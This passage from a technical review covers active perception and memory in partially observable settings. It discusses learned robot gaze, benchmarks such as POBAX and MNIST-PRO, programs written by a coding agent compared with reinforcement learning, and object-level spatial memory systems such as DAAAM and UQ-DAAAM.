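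With this training, the eye learned, without being shown where to look, to find a towel, stay on it during the grasp and then switch to the bucket where the towel belonged. In a separate test, an eye trained only to find objects located a towel outside its initial view in 87 per cent of trials, in 1.8 seconds on average.

*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr et al., 2026) splits the learning into two stages. First, a gaze policy learns to point two simulated eyes at a named object, and its reward rises as the point they fix on gets closer to the object. A second policy then learns which object to look at, with the hand's accuracy as its reward. The program simulates eye movement by cropping and warping images from one fixed stereo camera, keeping the most detail where the eyes point.

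The robot gains detail and focus, as in Mnih and colleagues' glimpses, but it cannot see anything hidden from the camera. On tasks where wrist cameras had a clear view, the learned-gaze system succeeded in 69 per cent of trials, compared with 64 per cent for policies that used those cameras. On tasks where the grasped object blocked the wrist cameras, it succeeded in 48 per cent, compared with 22 per cent. The wrist-camera policies also had a fixed camera overlooking the table, but when their wrist views were blocked, they did only about as well as policies with a fixed stereo view and no learned gaze.

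Searching for a hidden object is harder, because the agent has to move its camera through places where the object may not be. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulation that copying an all-seeing teacher also falls short here. The teacher went straight to the object, so the student, which had only a wrist camera, learned to head for the middle of the workspace. This worked in about 80 per cent of cases and failed when the object was in a corner, out of view. With the paper's method, the agent learned to scan the workspace and succeeded in 100 per cent of cases.

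The method copies recorded actions but weights each one by how good it was, maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{A(s,z,a)/\tau}\,\log \pi(a\mid z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is what the agent has seen and remembered, $s$ is the hidden state, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour better actions. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the action was than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. The critic estimates $A$ from both $s$ and $z$, which Baisero and Amato found necessary. It can therefore give a good search move a high advantage immediately, while the policy has to choose actions from $z$ alone.

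Hu and colleagues then had a real robot arm search shelves and cabinets for a toy. When the toy came into view, π0, a general-purpose robot policy with no memory, took over to grasp it. The learned search led to a successful grasp in 40 to 50 per cent of trials across four scenes, against 10 to 33 per cent for π0 alone and 0 to 40 per cent for the same method trained without hidden information. A hand-written routine that checked every hiding place did about as well in two scenes and worse in the other two, and took three to seven times as many steps. The robot learned these real search tasks entirely from recorded demonstrations, with no trial and error.

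### Moving to see past an obstacle

To see behind an obstacle, a camera has to change position, because turning on the spot leaves its viewpoint the same. In *Recovering the View*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated benchmark in which the robot sees only through a camera mounted on a separate arm. During the task, the simulator places an object between the camera and whatever the robot needs to see, and leaves it there. The policies learned to move the camera by imitating 100 human demonstrations per task, not by reinforcement learning.

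They measured how much more of the target the camera could see than it would have seen at the same moment if it had stayed where it was when the obstacle appeared. When obstacles appeared at unexpected times, their own policy gained 34.8 percentage points of visibility and completed 20.3 per cent of tasks. A large pretrained policy, π0.5, gained almost as much visibility, 34.4 points, but completed only 4.0 per cent of tasks, so in the terms of the T-maze formula it had learned to look but not to use what it saw. On the block-stacking task, no policy succeeded, although all recovered part of the view.

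*EgoReveal* (2026) also uses imitation, for tasks in which something hides part of the scene. People do the task wearing smart glasses, which record what they see and how their heads move. A policy trained on these recordings learns to predict the next stretch of camera movement from the current image and camera position. The demonstrations include how people look around, which recordings of a robot arm with a fixed camera leave out.

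A robot can also see through some obstacles by combining many views. *How Robot Dogs See the Unseeable* (Bimber, 2026) explains a method that Bimber and his colleagues published in *Science Robotics*. A four-legged robot sways from side to side behind vegetation, a movement called peering that many insects use to judge distance. The robot takes pictures with an ordinary camera as it sways, and a program combines them into the image that a metre-wide lens would produce if focused behind the leaves. Such a lens, which is too large for a robot to carry, would blur the leaves until they almost disappeared.

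Suppose the robot sways 1 metre in front of a target 5 metres away, with a twig 2 centimetres wide hanging 1 metre from the camera. The line from the camera to a point on the target moves 80 centimetres at the twig's distance, so the twig blocks that point in at most 2.5 per cent of the pictures and leaves only a faint trace in the combined image. If the twig hangs 10 centimetres in front of the target, the line moves only 2 centimetres there, and the twig can block the point in every picture. Peering therefore works best when the obstacle is far from the target, and it cannot help when a wall blocks every line of sight.

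Bimber describes the sway as a design borrowed from insects, not a movement the robot learned by trial and error. Learning it from reward would raise the same difficulty as the sign in the T-maze. Each picture taken during the sway may be as cluttered as the last, so swaying helps little until the agent can also combine the pictures.

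## How well do present agents cope, and how can one tell?

An agent can score well on a partially observable task without recovering what its view hides. Tao and colleagues found this with simulated robots whose sensors measure only joint positions or only joint velocities. Over 30 random seeds, a recurrent agent with these partial readings earned more reward, more often than not, than a memoryless agent with the full state. This happened with both the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker when the recurrent agent saw only positions.

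The recurrent network's advantage when given the full state cannot come from better information, because the full state already contains everything relevant to the next action. The network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by being easier to train. A researcher who compared the two kinds of agent only on partial readings would see the recurrent one win and might wrongly conclude that it had inferred the missing velocities.

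Settings unrelated to memory can also change the score. Agents usually train on many copies of an environment at once. On one maze, Tao and colleagues found that agents generally did better with 256 copies than with 64, given the same total experience, because each update then averages over more varied experience. A new memory method that runs with 256 copies can therefore beat an older one that ran with 64 even if its memory is no better. Network size also mattered on Walker with velocities only, where networks with 256 units per layer beat those with 64, which beat those with 32. Tao and colleagues recommend fixing such general settings for each environment and tuning only algorithm-specific settings, such as the learning rate.

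### Memory improvability

Equal settings are not enough to test an agent's memory if memory cannot improve performance on the task. Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if agents that receive more state information do better on it, other things being roughly equal. An agent that receives less information could hope to close the gap in scores by using memory well. If there is no gap, either the hidden information hardly matters or something else limits both agents.

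They explain the idea with a one-player version of Battleship, in which the agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, it learns only whether its last shot hit. In a "perfect memory" version, it sees a chart of all its past hits and misses. In the easiest version, it also sees the ships.

A simple example shows why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a 5 by 5 grid hides one ship that fills a single square. An agent that sees the ship needs one shot. An agent with a chart of its past shots never fires at the same square twice and needs 13 shots on average. A memoryless agent can do no better than fire at random, which takes 25 shots on average. If an agent with a learned memory averages 14 shots, it has closed 92 per cent of the gap between no memory and perfect memory. It has closed only 46 per cent of the gap between no memory and seeing the ship,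 but no memory of past shots could have given it the ship's location at the start.

For the real game, Tao and colleagues therefore set the ceiling at the average score of a policy that plays optimally from its belief. They also created a gap where the original task lacked a suitable one. In Crafter, they cropped the player's inventory out of the image, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. The ceiling there is the score of a transformer agent that can see the inventory.

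### Results on POBAX

Tao and colleagues collected tasks with such gaps in POBAX, an open-source benchmark that covers most of their eight forms of partial observability.

| Task | What the agent has to remember or work out |
|---|---|
| T-maze | Which way the sign pointed |
| RockSample, two sizes | What its unreliable sensor showed about each rock |
| Battleship, 10 by 10 with four ships | Where it has fired and what it hit |
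| Walker and HalfCheetah, velocities only | The positions of its joints |
| Two mazes with a view of 3 by 2 tiles | Its own position and the goal's |
| Ant and HalfCheetah from single images | Its velocities and the limbs it cannot see |
| Crafter without the inventory | What it carries and what is off screen |

Over 30 seeds, PPO with a recurrent network, the same agent with Allen and colleagues' λ-discrepancy loss, and PPO with a transformer memory all scored above the memoryless agent and below the agent with more state information. Since the general settings were the same for every method, the gains probably came from memory. The remaining gap shows that none of the three recovers all the information it could.

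A score between the floor and the ceiling doesn't show what the agent has stored. Wang, He and Jin's frozen recurrent networks, which recalled distant events without any training of their memory, could also score above the floor. Recall also doesn't show that an agent can drop outdated information. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with an endless T-maze and a task with coloured cubes, in which the agent must repeatedly replace old cues with new ones. These tests exposed limits in how well current memory architectures update what they store.

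The POBAX benchmark leaves out a third maze because none of the methods could solve it. In that maze, the agent has to work out where it is while rewards are rare and hard to find. Even the two easier mazes needed 256 and 512 parallel copies before agents learned them reliably, which takes a lot of computer memory. Later papers such as *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* use POBAX to compare new kinds of agent memory, but there seems to be no published solution to the third maze.

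*JAXenstein* (2026) describes a set of first-person environments and reports tests of recurrent PPO on them with several exploration methods. All of the methods did poorly on the easiest maze-navigation task. Even in a small, simple environment, the agent learned nothing unless it was also rewarded for exploring. A low score in a maze can therefore mean that the agent seldom reached the goal and so had little chance to learn what to remember.

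### Shrinking the view

The most direct way to measure how much a narrow view hurts performance is to change its size and leave the task alone. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* while comparing trained agents with programs. An AI coding agent, Codex running the model GPT-6 Astra, read an environment's source code and wrote a program to act in it. While acting, the program receives the same observations as a trained agent and does not consult the language model. It can store anything in its variables, so the coding agent in effect writes the memory function itself.

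On four MiniGrid tasks, they compared these programs with DQN. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | DQN, whole grid | DQN, 7×7 view | DQN, 5×5 view | Program, 7×7 view | Program, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and open a door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Find the goal in four rooms | 3 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 99 |
| Avoid moving obstacles | 5 | 91 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
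| Memory (go to the matching object) | 40 | 22 | 49 | 100 | 100 |

DQN did no better when it could see the whole grid on the first two tasks, and did far worse on the third. By Tao and colleagues' test, something other than the narrow view was limiting its performance, so its scores cannot be used to measure how much the narrow view hurts performance. On the Memory task, an agent that always reaches the fork and then guesses succeeds half the time, so even the best of DQN's three scores is not evidence that it remembered.

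The programs solved all four tasks almost every time with a view of 5 by 5 tiles, so that view contained enough information. They first needed one revision, because the versions written for the 7 by 7 view failed almost completely at any other size. Those versions also failed on the whole grid, where nothing is hidden, so the change of format caused the failures, not a lack of information. The coding agent made the revision by rereading the code, without further test play.

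DreamerV3, which has a memory, reached 80 per cent success on the first two MiniGrid tasks in all three runs, after 400,000 and 3.1 million steps respectively. It reached that mark in one of three runs on the task with moving obstacles, and in none on the Memory task within ten million steps. Programs written by a coding agent reached the same mark after 1,200 to 3,700 steps of test play. Those it wrote without access to the source code also solved all four tasks, but MiniGrid is a popular public library, so its rules were probably in the model's training data.

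Access to the source code helped the program deduce what it had not seen. In the four-room task, each inner wall has exactly one opening, so a program that uses this rule can fill in the rest of a wall once it finds the opening. The program written with the source code did this and needed 28.4 actions per episode. Programs written without it left those tiles unknown until they observed them, and needed 34.4.

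Zhang, Cui and colleagues then cut the view to 3 by 3 tiles on six tasks from BabyAI, a set of MiniGrid tasks with written instructions. They gave six learning methods the same recorded demonstrations, cropped to each view size. The Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions and attends to its own recent steps, performed best. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average number of steps per episode in brackets.

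| Task | Program, 7×7 | Program, 3×3 | Decision Transformer, 7×7 | Decision Transformer, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100 (5) | 100 (9) | 99 (8) | 98 (14) |
| Go to a named object | 100 (5) | 100 (8) | 80 (26) | 83 (28) |
| Go to several objects in order | 100 (60) | 100 (136) | 70 (577) | 73 (558) |
| Put one object next to another | 100 (12) | 100 (18) | 13 (119) | 16 (117) |
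| Unlock a door among distractions | 100 (16) | 100 (27) | 85 (166) | 80 (218) |
| All skills combined | 96 (159) | 95 (233) | 45 (1,004) | 41 (1,012) |

When its view shrank from 49 tiles to 9, the program built a map from what it had seen, remembered where objects were, and took up to about twice as many steps. The Decision Transformer's average success stayed at 65 per cent, and the other five methods lost between 0 and 7 percentage points. These small losses do not show that the methods coped well, because they put one object next to another in fewer than 20 per cent of episodes at every view size. Most of their difficulty therefore came from something other than the limited view. The averages also hide some large losses, such as BEAR's fall from 57 to 26 per cent on the task with several objects in order.

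Shortening the sight range in StarCraft battles harmed some programs much more than others. Each unit normally sees to a distance of 9. Zhang, Cui and colleagues cut this to 5 in a battle of eight marines against nine, and a rule-based program's win rate fell from 85 to 4 per cent. Revising the program without test play left it at 2 per cent. QMIX, a standard method for training teams, won about 95 per cent of battles at every range. The shorter range therefore still gave enough information to win, but the program's rules relied on details about nearby units that it no longer had.

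### Reading a digit through a small window

In *MNIST-PRO*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) tested ten general-purpose models that can read both text and images, without training them for the task. Each image shows a handwritten digit, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, behind a grey mask with a 64 by 64 window. At each step, the model moves the window by 32 pixels or names the digit. It may take up to 36 steps, enough to sweep the whole image. In a harder version, it must read two digits side by side within 78 steps. Each version used 100 images.

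The window covers the same fraction of the image as the one Mnih and colleagues' network used when it learned to read digits. The task was easier for that network because it had been trained on it and could jump to any location, but its low error rate shows that a few glimpses of this size can be enough.

The general-purpose models did much worse. Their accuracy ranged from 83 to 99 per cent when one whole digit was in view. When they saw the digits through the window, with every earlier glimpse still in the conversation, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, correctly read 75 per cent of single digits and 47 per cent of pairs. Five of the ten models read no pairs correctly.

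Toh and colleagues then compared four ways of carrying information from one glimpse to the next:

- **Past images:** the model can look back at all its earlier glimpses and moves.
- **Written notes:** the model sees only the current glimpse, plus the thoughts it has written down so far.
- **Notes with coordinates:** the model also records where on a grid it saw each feature.
- **Assembled picture:** a program pastes the glimpses into one image at the right places.

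The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of the models, first for one digit and then for two. For the last column, the program assembled the glimpses the model had collected while working from written notes, and the model answered again from the assembled picture.

| Model | Whole image | Past images | Written notes | Notes with coordinates | Assembled picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98 / 97 | 65 / 22 | 54 / 6 | 57 / 28 | 81 / 51 |
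| Claude 5 Opus | 93 / 91 | 43 / 13 | 41 / 13 | 36 / 15 | 76 / 67 |
| Claude 5 Fable | 95 / 89 | 47 / 15 | 38 / 18 | 45 / 23 | 81 / 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning effort | 92 / 79 | 56 / 29 | 37 / 3 | 39 / 5 | 65 / 26 |

No format that the models produced themselves was best for all of them. A picture assembled from the glimpses a model had already seen raised accuracy for every model tested with it. Claude 5 Opus went from 13 to 67 per cent on pairs of digits, so it had already seen enough to read most of them but had failed to combine the glimpses. The picture helped less when the program updated it after every step. With these updates, Gemini 3.7 Flash read only 68 per cent of single digits and 38 per cent of pairs, probably in part because it stopped looking sooner.

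Stopping too soon was a common failure. Toh and colleagues examined 1,600 attempts to identify pairs of digits by models that worked from notes, with or without coordinates. In 323 of them, the model named only one digit, and in 238 of those it had seen no pixel of the other. The models seem to have mistaken the blank space beside a digit for the end of the image. These attempts used about 15 of the 78 available steps.

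Looking longer helped only up to a point. Models that had seen more than three quarters of both digits were still right only 26 per cent of the time. Some held on to an early mistake. Toh and colleagues checked 39 attempts by Gemini 3.7 Flash. In 17 of them the model had written down a wrong digit, and in 15 of those it kept that digit in its final answer. An agent that tracked a belief state would have kept some probability on other digits and revised it as more strokes came into view.

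To separate the models' skill at looking from their skill at reading, Toh and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash read the pictures assembled from GPT-5.6 Sol's glimpses. Accuracy on single digits rose from 66.5 to 84.3 per cent, so part of Sol's problem was reading the picture. On pairs of digits that Sol had explored using written notes, accuracy rose less, from 26 to 33 per cent, because Sol had found both digits in only 38 per cent of attempts. Gemini read both digits correctly in 86.8 per cent of those attempts and in none of the others.

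The size of the window mattered far more here than in BabyAI. With all its past images available, Gemini 3.7 Flash read 3 per cent of pairs through a 32-pixel window, 22 per cent through the standard 64-pixel one and 74 per cent through a 128-pixel one. A wider window leaves fewer pieces to join, and these models are weak at joining them. The programs in BabyAI stored exact coordinates and joined their views without difficulty.

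Some models can make up for this weakness by writing such a program themselves. When Toh and colleagues let Gemini 3.7 Flash run code, it wrote programs to stitch its glimpses together without being told to. It also looked longer, taking 41 steps per pair instead of 28, and read 88 per cent of single digits and 63 per cent of pairs. GPT-5.6 Terra did not improve when it could run code. It found a useful stitching method and saved it in notes for later attempts, but used it in only about 2 per cent of them. The ten models do not include GPT-6 Astra, which wrote Zhang, Cui and colleagues' programs, so newer models may already do better.

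### Robots with a blocked view

Robot tests also show that a policy can see something without using it. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, π0.5 recovered about as much of the view as their own policy but completed far fewer tasks, so measuring view recovery alone would have missed the difference.

Hari and colleagues' wrist-camera policies did much worse when the grasped object blocked the cameras, but the clear and blocked views came from different tasks, so the blocked tasks may also have been harder for other reasons. The improvement from a learned gaze on the blocked tasks is more reliable evidence, because both kinds of policy faced the same tasks. To find out how much of the remaining failure comes from the blocked view, one would have to run the same policies on the same tasks with an unobstructed view, as Tao and colleagues do with their ceilings.

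These tests last seconds or minutes and take place around one table. A robot that moves through a building also has to remember things it passed half an hour ago.

### Recording where things were

Some recent systems give a robot an explicit record of what it saw, where and when, instead of training a network to remember. Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone (2025), in *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, call theirs DAAAM. It takes video from a camera that also measures depth, and works in five steps:

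1. It divides each image into segments, follows each segment from frame to frame, and places it on a three-dimensional map. This runs at the camera's rate of ten images per second.
2. It selects a few frames to describe, since describing every frame would take too long. It finds the smallest number of frames that together show every object, allows one more, and assigns each object to a selected frame in which it is large and central.
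3. A captioning model writes a detailed description of all the selected objects in one batch, which is about ten times as fast as describing them one by one.
4. If an object has nearly the same shape, position and description as one already on the map, DAAAM merges the two and adds the new description and its time to the object's history.
5. It groups objects and stretches of floor into regions. A language model can then answer questions by searching the objects, the regions and the robot's own path.

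The system runs in real time, but its descriptions arrive about ten seconds late. Gorlo and colleagues tested it on recordings of up to 35.8 minutes and 1.64 kilometres, with yes-or-no questions and questions about where something was or when something happened. ReMEmbR, an earlier system, stores descriptions of video clips without placing each object on a map. For each measure, the table shows the better result from two versions of ReMEmbR.

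| System | Yes-or-no questions right | Average error in position | Average error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReMEmbR | 46% | 53.5 m | 2.3 min |
| DAAAM | 71% | 41.8 m | 1.8 min |
| UQ-DAAAM | 76% | 37.8 m | 1.6 min |

The gains are clear, but the accuracy is modest. The answer to most of the yes-or-no questions is "yes", so a system that always answered "yes" would be right more than half the time. An average error of 40 metres might lead a robot to the right part of a site, but not to an object it has to pick up. In a separate test, the system had to match every step of an instruction to the right object in a building. It succeeded in 11.2 per cent of cases, against 8.8 per cent for the best earlier method.

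As with the digits, no single format was best for every question. When Gorlo and colleagues replaced the written descriptions with cropped pictures of the objects, accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 71 to 78 per cent, but errors in position and time grew.

Written descriptions can also be wrong. A captioning model that sees an object from far away, or partly hidden, may describe it confidently and incorrectly, and DAAAM stores the result as fact. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, extend the system to UQ-DAAAM, which estimates how far it can trust each description. It describes every object from three views and turns each caption into a vector, so that captions with similar meanings point in similar directions. The uncertainty score is

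$$u = \log\det\left(Z^\top Z + \lambda I\right)$$

where the columns of $Z$ are the caption vectors, each made longer if the captioning model was unsure of its words, and $\lambda$ is a tiny constant. The determinant measures how far the captions spread out. For two confident captions whose similarity is $c$, it is about $1-c^2$. That is almost 0 if they agree completely, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 1 if they are unrelated.

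If the uncertainty score is too high, UQ-DAAAM describes the object from up to two more views and merges the captions, giving priority to the later ones where they conflict. This brought 92.3 per cent of the uncertain objects below the threshold. When Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone put the same effort into the objects with the poorest views instead, they resolved 34.2 per cent. UQ-DAAAM reduced the average position error from 41.7 to 25.4 metres on questions about medium-length stretches of the recording, but increased it from 53.5 to 58.9 metres on the longest.

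The score measures agreement between captions, which can match and still be wrong, for example when three views show the same misleading side of an object. The system also does not perform active perception, because the extra views come from frames the robot has already recorded. If a box hid part of an object in all of those frames, the robot would have to go back and look from another side to see it.

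Other researchers point to information that such maps leave out. According to *Worth Remembering* (2026), existing systems, including DAAAM, keep no record of separate events, so they cannot answer questions such as who dropped a vase. *GESTO* (2026) adds that most such maps list objects but not the activities that connect them to people. *LVMem* (2026) notes that the maps take work to build and maintain, and proposes an image-based memory instead.

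The tests also leave out a problem that perceptual aliasing would cause, because Gorlo and colleagues gave every system the robot's true position at every moment. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to work out its position from what it sees, and if two corridors look the same, it may record the contents of one as belonging to the other. Extra captions would not expose that mistake, because every description of the objects could still be correct.
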